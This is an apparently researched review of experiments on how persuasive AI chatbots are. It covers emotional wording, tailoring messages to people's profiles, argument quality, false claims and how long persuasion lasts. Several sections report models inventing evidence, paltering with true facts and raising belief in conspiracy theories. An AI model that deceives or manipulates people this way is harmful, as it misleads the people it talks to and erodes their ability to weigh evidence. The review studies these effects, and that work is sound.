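Dönmez and Falenska gave crowdworkers 100 pairs of replies. Each pair had a human comment that had earned a delta, meaning it had changed the poster's mind, and a reply by GPT-3.5 to the same post. In 83 pairs, most of the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. But the poster never saw that reply, and the crowdworkers were guessing about a stranger, so their answers are better evidence of which reply they liked. Most of them agreed with the model's reply in 92 cases and with the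 human comment in 66.

Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, also measured judgements. When Americans used ChatGPT to check climate claims, more positive replies were associated with higher credibility ratings. Tone was not randomly assigned, so the topic or the user's questions could have affected both the tone and the ratings.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

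Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came closer to isolating emotional wording. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments, mostly from parliamentary debates. Each pair had one emotional and one calm argument for the same position. GPT-4o then toned down the emotional argument and made the calm one more emotional. Readers who checked 50 of the rewrites rated their similarity in content to the originals 4.5 out of 5 on average.

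This produced four versions of each pair: the original, one with only the emotional argument rewritten, one with only the calm argument rewritten, and one with both rewritten. Readers said which argument in each version was more convincing, or called it a tie. Chen and Eger compared each of the three altered versions with the original and calculated:

share of a given outcome = (1/n) × Σ (Cᵢ ÷ 3)

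Here n is the number of pairs, and Cᵢ is the number of the three comparisons for pair i that had a given outcome: no change, a shift in favour of the more emotional wording, or a shift against it. Suppose a reader kept her original preference in two altered versions but stopped preferring the emotional argument in the third, where its emotion had been removed. That pair would count as two-thirds unchanged and one-third in favour of emotion.

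Between 54% and 62% of judgements did not change, depending on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary debates, shifts in favour of emotion were more common than shifts against it, by 8 percentage points on average. For arguments from an online debate portal, the two kinds of shift were about equally common. For a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics often call for factual evidence.

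An unchanged judgement doesn't prove that the wording had no effect. If one argument is much better than the other, emotional wording could make it somewhat more or less convincing without changing which one wins.

The judgements that did change are also hard to interpret, because people are inconsistent and might choose differently on a second reading of identical texts. The scoring can make this inconsistency look like an effect of emotion. Any change counts as evidence that emotion helps if the reader first preferred the emotional argument, and as evidence that it hurts if she first preferred the calm one. If the emotional arguments in a collection happened to be better, the results would therefore seem to favour emotion even if all the changes were random. Showing some readers the same pair twice would measure how often their choices change when the texts don't.

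In their main experiment, Chen, Greschner and colleagues took 200 examples of five common fallacies, such as attacking the opponent or generalizing from too few cases, and had four models add emotion to them in three ways. Three people read each argument, named any fallacy they saw, and rated how convincing the argument was.

| Version of the argument | What the model added | Success at naming the fallacy (0–1) | Convincingness (standard deviations from average) |
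|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | A sentence that paints a mental picture | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Loaded words | Words with strong positive or negative associations | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | A personal story | 0.468 | 0.10 |

Emotional wording evidently made it harder for people to say what was wrong with an argument but hardly made the argument more convincing. People's scores for naming fallacies were about 14.5% lower for the emotional versions, which were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average. The score combines how many fallacies of each type people caught with how often they were right when they named that type.

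The loaded words are the best test of wording because they leave the content almost unchanged, and they made the arguments slightly less convincing. Storytelling did best, but it also adds content. In one example, a model added a story to an argument for paranormal activity, about a trip to a haunted hotel that had produced "compelling evidence". A reader who found this version more convincing may have been responding to the extra evidence, though it was weak, rather than to the excitement of the story.

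The arguments were also so weak that 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Emotional wording might help an argument more if readers were already inclined to take it seriously.

When readers reported feeling fear, sadness or enjoyment, they rated the argument about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Those who felt afraid or sad were also worse at naming the fallacy than those who felt nothing. Fear may make people less critical, but someone who already believes in a threat is also likely both to fear it and to find a warning about it convincing.

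### Emotional wording and changes of opinion

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how much written arguments changed people's opinions. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. The claims were about unfamiliar issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration. In four separate prompts, the researchers told the model to write a compelling case, to reason logically, to write as an expert using appeals to emotion, logic and credibility, or to invent facts and sources if that would help.

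Rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logic and evidence, and the prompt that let the model make things up worked best. This was an early sign of what much larger experiments found about the information prompt in 2025. But it is weak evidence about the effect of emotion itself, because the expert prompt asked for emotion, argument and credibility at once. The models tested, up to Claude 3 Opus, are also long out of date.

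*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analysed the wording of the arguments from that experiment. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and more moral language than people's, but were not significantly more or less emotional. The best model was about as persuasive as the human writers, so it evidently matched them without more emotional wording.

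In the largest test of wording, which did not involve AI, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026, *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*) showed 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland eight statements each about the climate. Half of the statements were true and half were false. Three of the eight were neutral, and each of the other five used a different persuasion technique, drawn at random from seven. People rated their agreement with the main claim on a six-point scale, then saw the statement again and rated how convincing it was.

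Nobody rated the claims beforehand, so the researchers estimated each technique's effect by comparing agreement after the neutral and altered versions.

| Technique | Example of the wording | Change in agreement | Change in rated persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Renowned climate scientists are confident" | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Black-and-white choice | "There is no middle ground" | −0.01 | −0.03 |
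| Appeal to popularity | "The overwhelming majority of people and scientists agrees" | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Casting doubt | Opponents "evidently lack elementary knowledge" | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Loaded language | "It is foolish to" | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Conversation-stopping cliché | "It's that simple" | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Name-calling | "Only wannabe-experts disregard" | −0.26 | −0.36 |

Loaded language lowered agreement by 0.12 points, equivalent to a little over 2 points on a 0–100 scale, and the drop was about the same for true and false statements. Whether a statement was true affected agreement about ten times as much as loaded language did. Only two techniques made people agree more with false statements, and neither relies mainly on emotion. Appeals to authority raised agreement with false statements by about 0.17 points, and black-and-white choices raised it by about 0.09.

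The table also shows why persuasiveness ratings are a poor substitute for measured agreement. Name-calling lowered the ratings more than it lowered agreement, and the gap was wider for true statements, where ratings fell by 0.62 and agreement by 0.35. But loaded language lowered agreement slightly more than it lowered the ratings, so researchers can't estimate the effect on people's opinions by simply scaling down their ratings.

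Vijaykumar (2026), in *The clickbait paradox*, reports a similar reaction to sensational style among 203 adults. Clickbait wording made social media posts, especially accurate ones, seem less truthful and less credible. The study again measured how people judged the posts, not whether the posts persuaded them, but the results fit the drop in agreement that Bruns and colleagues measured.

The statements that used a technique were longer than the neutral ones, averaging 65 words instead of 42, and people found them harder to understand. The overall negative effect remained after adjusting for difficulty, but length could still have contributed to it. The examples of loaded language are a bigger limitation. Phrases such as "It is foolish to" and "Do not be misguided" risk insulting the reader, and people who resent an insult may still be persuaded by appeals to pity or hope.

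Pity is also difficult to study by changing only the words. The resident feels sorry for the boy with asthma because he spent the winter in and out of hospital, and no choice of adjectives would affect her as much as that fact. An experimenter who keeps the facts the same in both versions has to mention the hospital stays in both or in neither. Such an experiment can show that "filthy" and "thunders" add little, but it can't detect an emotional appeal that works by telling people something sad, because that appeal would have the same effect in both versions.

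## Whether tailoring the message to the person explains the effect

The same sad fact doesn't move everyone. A resident whose son has asthma may think for days about the boy by the ring road, while her neighbour, who runs a delivery firm, may think only about what the charge would cost him. A chatbot that knew which of them it was talking to could choose its material to suit that person. Many people who worry about persuasive AI expect its power to come from this kind of tailoring.

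Researchers use "personalization" for two different things. Profile matching means choosing a message to suit a category the person belongs to, such as an age group, party or personality type. If a chatbot knows that the resident is anxious by temperament, it might dwell on lung disease. Answering stated reasons means responding to what the person has said. If the resident writes that she works late and the buses stop at eleven, the chatbot might tell her that the charge would pay for night buses.

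When a chatbot answers an objection that a person has raised, it is using ordinary argument. She knows which objection it is addressing and can say so if the answer fails. If the chatbot instead matches its message to a profile of her, she may never find out why she got that message, and the chatbot could use the profile to exploit a weakness. The profile is also only a guess about what matters to her. For example, an anxious person may not be anxious about her lungs.

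Profile matching can only help if different messages work best on different people. Suppose a message about clean air would raise support by 8 points among younger residents and 6 among older ones, while a message about safer streets would raise it by 5 points among younger residents and 7 among older ones. If the two groups are the same size, sending everyone the clean-air message raises support by 7 points on average. Sending each group the message that works better for it raises support by 7.5 points, so targeting adds only half a point. It would add more if the groups' reactions differed more.

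### Evidence that profile matching works

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with different personalities and values. They tested these on 1,788 people in seven small experiments. In one, ChatGPT wrote an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People marked on a scale which ad worked better on them, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

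Among 471 people, each standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverted ad. Openness to experience showed a similar pattern, but agreeableness did not. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made no clear difference. Of the 33 effects tested across all the experiments, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

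*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar pattern with ten real political ads from Facebook. People rated an ad as more persuasive when its appeal to openness was closer to their own level of openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings about targeting did not remove the advantage of matched ads.

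Most of these results are ratings of ads, which are a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind. When Matz and colleagues showed 320 people only one ad or speech per topic, matched messages got better ratings but had no clear effect on how much people said they would pay or donate. Comparing an ad for extraverts with one for introverts also can't show that a matched ad works better than an ordinary one, because the mismatched ad may put people off.

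The last experiment by Matz and colleagues dealt with that problem. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they already knew, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad suited to their most unusual trait. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though nobody in the experiment had to spend any money. For a pair of trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and both could be due to chance.

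The best evidence for profile matching in conversation comes from debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans spend about ten minutes debating questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

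Afterwards, people who had faced GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who had faced a human without them (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rose by less than 81.2%. If 40% of people had ended up on their human opponent's side, this increase in the odds would raise that to about 55%.

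The 81.2% also combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data improved GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. With about 150 people in each of those two groups, the improvement is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but leaves out that this persuader was human.

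In the debates, people tended to move further towards their assigned side after arguing for it, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data. So the data may have helped GPT-4 partly by stopping people from convincing themselves.

### Evidence that it adds little

Larger experiments on political opinions have found much less benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed most of their 8,587 American participants a message of about 200 words from GPT-4 on one of four policies. The message was written for the reader's own attributes, written for someone else's, or generic. A control group read nothing.

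The generic messages had an average persuasive effect of 6.20 percentage points, compared with 4.83 for accurately targeted messages and 3.12 for those aimed at the wrong person. The difference between the generic and accurately targeted messages could be due to chance. GPT-4 used between one and nine of a person's attributes, and each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

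Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may have little to do with who is reading. GPT-4 may lack accurate information about what particular groups think. Or its messages may present the most common view in a group as if every member held it, which could come across as a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say they expect future experiments to find some advantage from profile matching.

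Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also compared generic and targeted messages, in two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total. One was about immigration and the other about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. Both kinds of message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The experiments could have missed a targeting advantage of 1 percentage point, but probably not one of 2.

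The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which tested three ways of tailoring the message. The simplest put the person's first rating and written reasons into the model's prompt. The other two also used nine personal details, including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. The table shows how much more persuasive the models were with personal information than without it.

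| Method | What the researchers did | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gave the model the person's rating and reasons | −0.06, 0.06 and 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further on persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal information | 0.02 |
| Reward model | Used a second model, which saw the personal information, to pick the most promising of several replies | 0.35, 0.78 and 0.89 |
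| Fine-tuning and reward model | Combined the two | 0.94 |

Where a row has several numbers, they come from different rounds or groups of models. The margins of error, about 0.4 to 1.4 pp, are too large for the table to show which method is best. Averaged over these and three other comparisons, personal information added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp. This gain is real, but telling the model to use facts added about five times as much.

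None of these methods tested profile matching alone, because they all included the person's own rating and reasons. The 0.43 percentage point estimate is therefore for the combined effect of the profile and this other information. Unless the profile and the stated reasons worked against each other, neither can have added much.

### Why the results differ

Until recently, few experiments comparing models with people had personalized the messages. Hölbling and colleagues found only one in their review that had explicitly done so.

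How well tailoring appears to work depends a good deal on the comparison group. For messages about NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts measured an effect of 5.62 pp with accurate targeting and 0.96 pp with false targeting, but the generic message had a larger effect than either, at 8.37 pp. Accurate targeting looks effective in this case only when compared with false targeting. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports something similar for charity appeals. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person raised the least money in both of its studies, but appeals written for the right sort of person raised more than generic ones in only one. Tailoring a message to the wrong person seems to weaken it more reliably than accurate tailoring strengthens it.

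The quality of the generic message matters too, because a weak one would leave more room for improvement. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on adapting persuasion to signals from people's bodies, notes that large studies have found little benefit from targeting compared with strong generic prompts.

Some topics also give a persuader more to choose from. As Matz and colleagues point out, an ad for Rome can offer nightlife to one person and museums to another, but an ad for a pair of trainers has less to vary. A policy may also leave less to vary, since the congestion charge would have the same effect on traffic whoever reads about it. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage over a human on topics where people's opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong.

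Targeting may also matter more when the model can't say much. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 5% chance of mattering to the resident, 37 claims would probably include at least one that did. With three claims, the chance is only 14%, so knowing which claim to make would help a lot. Short messages can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average conversation in the 2025 experiments contained only 5.6 checkable claims, and personal information added little there.

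How the model uses a profile could matter more than whether it has one. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 debated in much the same style with or without personal data, and they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, one-sentence summaries of the arguments looked much the same for targeted and generic messages. Targeting apparently changed the presentation but not the main argument. If so, it is not surprising that targeting didn't help, since emotional wording adds little when the argument stays the same.

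### Answering what people say

A model in a conversation can respond to people's reasons without any special set-up, which makes it hard to measure how much this helps. When Hackenburg and colleagues withheld a participant's written reasons from the model, the participant could still type them in the first message. Their prompt method therefore tested whether it helps to know someone's reasons from the start, but not whether it helps to answer them.

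A message that can't respond to anyone is a better comparison. In the same experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it had an effect 2.9 pp larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 pp, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 pp larger. So the message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third probably overstates the value of answering people, since the conversations were also longer.

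Argyle and colleagues found that six-turn conversations were about as persuasive as a single message. They also tested motivational interviewing, in which the model asks about people's own experiences and doubts but offers no new arguments. It was often the least persuasive approach and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. Like the weak results for deep canvassing, this suggests that asking people for their reasons does little to persuade them unless the model then answers those reasons.

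Answering people's stated reasons seems most useful in the conspiracy conversations, where the model argued against the evidence each believer had named. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as an earlier example of personalization by prompt, but it has little in common with choosing an ad to suit an introvert. The model needed to know which evidence a believer relied on, because even a good explanation of how steel weakens in a fire does not address doubts about the moon landing.

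That doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. Believers in the same theory often cite the same few pieces of evidence, so a well-written general rebuttal might have covered most of what they raised. Researchers could test this by giving some believers a rebuttal of their own evidence and others a rebuttal of evidence that another believer in the same theory cited, keeping the length and number of facts equal.

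### Memory and richer data

A chatbot that remembers past conversations could both tailor its message to a person's profile and answer the reasons they have given. For example, it might have worked out that the resident worries easily and also recall that she complained about the buses last week.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of giving a model knowledge about the person it is talking to. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of their answers to a long survey about their personality and life, and a third had no personal information.

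People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first conversation, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. For the version with a memory, the memory can't explain this, because there was nothing to remember on the first day. The instructions to personalize may have made the chatbot sound presumptuous. The gap narrowed over the following days, particularly for the version with the survey.

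However, in one test at the end of the study, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations). Akbulut and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These chatbots gave advice and had no position to argue for, so the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion. Five days is also much less than the months of history a regular user builds up. A more direct test would have a model argue for a policy with people who have used it for a year. For some, the model would get only the reasons they had given in the past, for others only a profile inferred from their conversations, and for the rest neither.

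## Whether people respond to the quality of the arguments

A chatbot's arguments vary in quality, even when it tailors them to the listener. If people change their minds by weighing what it tells them, true and well-supported claims should persuade them more than false ones. Petty and Cacioppo's theory of two routes to persuasion also predicts that an opinion someone has thought through will last longer than one based on a cue, such as the length of a message.

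But people can respond to reasons without being able to verify them. When the chatbot tells the resident that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, she can judge whether the cities are really alike and whether a fifth is enough to matter, but she can't tell during the conversation whether the figure is true. An invented figure gives her the same apparent reason to change her mind as a real one. So even if false claims persuade as well as true ones, people may still be thinking about what the claims say.

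### Arguing for and against the same theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing for one was nearly always arguing for something false.

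The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence whichever side it argued for, except where noted in the table. A claim counts as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 in the fact-check.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
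| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The studies had no control group, so these changes are measured from before the conversation to after it. In earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to the model about an unrelated topic hardly changed their belief.

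When the models were free to lie, they raised belief about as well as they lowered it. Similarly, in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude led people to wrong answers at least as well as to right ones. Lying more didn't obviously help. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief less.

In the first study, people rated the arguments for a false theory as stronger than the arguments against it, at 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5. They also said the model promoting the theory gave them more new information. They had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against one was also contradicting them, which may have made its arguments less welcome.

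Arguing for the truth did seem to produce large changes more often. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the fourth study.

The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20 points. People may want more certainty before saying something in public than before reporting a belief on a slider. Nobody posted anything,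 so these figures reflect only stated intentions.

Before leaving, people who had heard the model argue for a theory read that it might have used false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, their belief in the theory fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

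One would expect such a complete reversal if the claims had produced the belief and were then corrected. But the warning may have contributed by discrediting the first model. People might also adopt the view of whichever model they talked to last. The fourth study provides some evidence against this second explanation, because people who had heard the case against a theory kept their new opinion after the same kind of corrective conversation.

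### Arguing for a falsehood with true claims

In the third study, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly affected its success at undermining them.

Part of the drop occurred because the model stopped doing what the researchers had asked. In 14.8% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had started to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then

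0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55

and x is about 7.8 points. So even when the model did argue for the theory, it lost about a third of the 11.9-point effect it had had when it could lie.

That loss suggests that good arguments for false claims are hard to find. A model arguing that astronauts landed on the moon can cite the rocks they brought back and the reflectors they left there, but one arguing that the landing was faked soon runs out of facts that support its case. It then has to invent evidence or use facts that only hint at a plot. The instruction removed the invented evidence, so it made only the arguments for false claims less persuasive. The persuadees didn't have to detect any lies, because the instruction limited what the model could write.

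The number of claims doesn't easily explain the loss. Conversations averaged 12.6 relevant, checkable claims without the instruction and 12.0 with it. If quantity alone had persuaded people, belief in the false theories should have risen almost as much with the instruction as without it. More likely, people find a true fact that hints at a plot less convincing than an invented one that seems to prove it, which would mean that they respond to the content of the claims. However, the averages combine conversations for and against the theories, so the number of claims in those promoting the theories may have fallen more than these figures show.

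Even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies and by 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model promoting a theory about a vaccine could truthfully write that American health officials once withheld treatment from hundreds of men with syphilis to study the disease. That fact is relevant to whether officials can be trusted, but it isn't evidence about the vaccine. A fact-checker who looked only at the individual claim would find nothing wrong.

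The comparison with the standard model is also less reliable than a randomized one, because the researchers recruited people for each study separately. Participants in the third study were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, because age did not predict how easily the models persuaded people, and the arguments against the theories worked about as well in both studies.

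GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved much like GPT-4o under the accuracy instruction, even though it wasn't given that instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to lie, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that favours the truth, but Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory as instructed.

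### More claims, fewer of them true

A model can also run out of good arguments for a reasonable conclusion if it has to produce enough of them. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

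David Rand, who worked on these experiments, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and turn to worse ones. He doesn't think that lies are more compelling than the truth.

The information prompt could have made GPT-4o more persuasive even if the false claims didn't help at all, because it also increased the number of accurate claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with others. If the numbers were exactly 25 and 10, it made about 15.5 accurate claims with the information prompt and 7.8 without it, although a smaller share of its claims were accurate with the information prompt.

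Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of falsehood directly by telling a model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make information up. It was 0.7 percentage points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction hardly made the model less accurate. Across all conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Further training on successful conversations made the open models' claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

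These findings don't show that people discount false claims. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.75), compared with 89% for the number of all claims. If people had ignored the false claims, leaving them out of the count should have improved the prediction or left it unchanged. With only 13 conditions, the gap between the two figures may not be reliable, but the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

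People rarely noticed the falsehoods either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up", so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Some of the inaccuracies may have been too small to matter. If traffic fell by 18% and the chatbot wrote 21%, a fact-checker might mark the claim as wrong, but the correct figure would support the charge almost as well. A reader persuaded by that claim has hardly failed to weigh the argument. A better measure would record how much correcting its facts weakens each argument.

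### When people can check

If people fall for false claims because they can't check them, they should be harder to mislead when they know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The participants rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

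On questions where people had little confidence in their answer, whether the model argued for the right answer made no clear difference to how often it persuaded them. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

When people were confident in their answers, the model persuaded them more often if it was right. The researchers looked only at each person's first conversation, before the model had any record to be judged by, and only at cases where it disagreed with the person. In the first two experiments combined, it persuaded 84% of people when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Both groups were confident, but the people it wrongly disagreed with had the right answer, and they presumably held out more often because they knew something that the model's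 argument contradicted.

Conversation seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the model for some people with a hint that named an answer without giving a reason. Among people who didn't find out whether they had been right, those who disagreed with the hint followed it 25% of the time when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. In conversations, the corresponding figures were 81% and 48%. Giving reasons made people much more likely to agree, particularly with the right answer. The model was always right for some people and always wrong for others, so its earlier answers may have contributed to the gap. On the first question alone, the gap in conversations was only 6 points.

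The model could still talk many people out of answers they knew. The last question in that experiment was the one each person had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had received no feedback on earlier questions, it talked 48% out of the right answer if it had been wrong every time before, and 38% if it had been right every time. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each question, those figures were 21% and 67%. Feedback therefore made people more careful if the model had been wrong before, and much less careful if it had been right.

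Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the right answer helped human advisors more than it helped GPT-5, though this difference could be due to chance. Human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. A real difference would make sense, because someone who half-remembers school physics would struggle to defend a wrong answer, while a model can write a fluent explanation for either.

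An argument can also be good without containing many facts to check. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a model when few facts were available, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the model lowered people's belief in the conspiracy theories they held by about 7 points in each case, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. A written list of the known facts lowered it by only about 1 point.

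The model had very little evidence to offer about the Trump assassination attempt. It used a smaller share of its sentences for facts and logic than in conversations about older theories, and a larger share for urging caution while little was known or asking what would count as evidence. These are also fair reasons, but they contain almost no claims that a fact-checker could count. The effects were much smaller than the 17-point effect in the original conspiracy experiment. This is consistent with the idea that evidence makes an argument stronger, but the people, models and theories also differed.

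### How long the change lasts

Petty and Cacioppo predict that persuasion lasts longer when people weigh an argument, because they connect it with what they already know and add thoughts of their own. If the resident works out that fewer cars would mean a faster bus, she can return to that reason whenever the bus is late, even after she has forgotten the chatbot's figures. If she agreed only because the chatbot gave so many figures, she has little to sustain her support once the memory of being impressed fades.

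Several experiments have gone back to people later.

| Conversations | Effect at the time | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories (2024) | About 17 points | 2 months | No detectable decline |
| GPT-4o on British politics (2025) | About 9 pp | 1 month | 36% and 42% in two rounds |
| Newer models on British policy (2026) | 12.9 pp | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 pp, or 14% |
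| Human persuaders on the same policies (2026) | 7.3 pp | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 pp, or 5% |

How long the effects lasted seems at first to support the theory. The conversations in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* addressed the evidence each believer had given, which people would probably think hard about, and the change lasted. Political conversations moved people less, and much of the change disappeared. Science News reports that the effects on American voters had also weakened after a month but were still detectable.

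But conspiracy theories and policies differ in other ways that affect how long an opinion lasts. Someone who learns why the World Trade Center collapsed may not think about it again for two months, while someone persuaded to support a tax or a congestion charge will keep hearing from newspapers, politicians and friends who oppose it. If one of them gives her a good reason to change back, the data will show the persuasive effect fading, even though she weighed the arguments both times.

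The political results don't fit a steady decline. If the effect had faded at a constant rate to 14% after ten months, about 82% should have been left after one month (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14). The 2025 study found only half that. Perhaps most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts. That could happen if a few people had thought the arguments through and the rest had relied on cues, or equally if everyone forgot most of what they had read. The two studies also used different models and issues, so their results may not be comparable.

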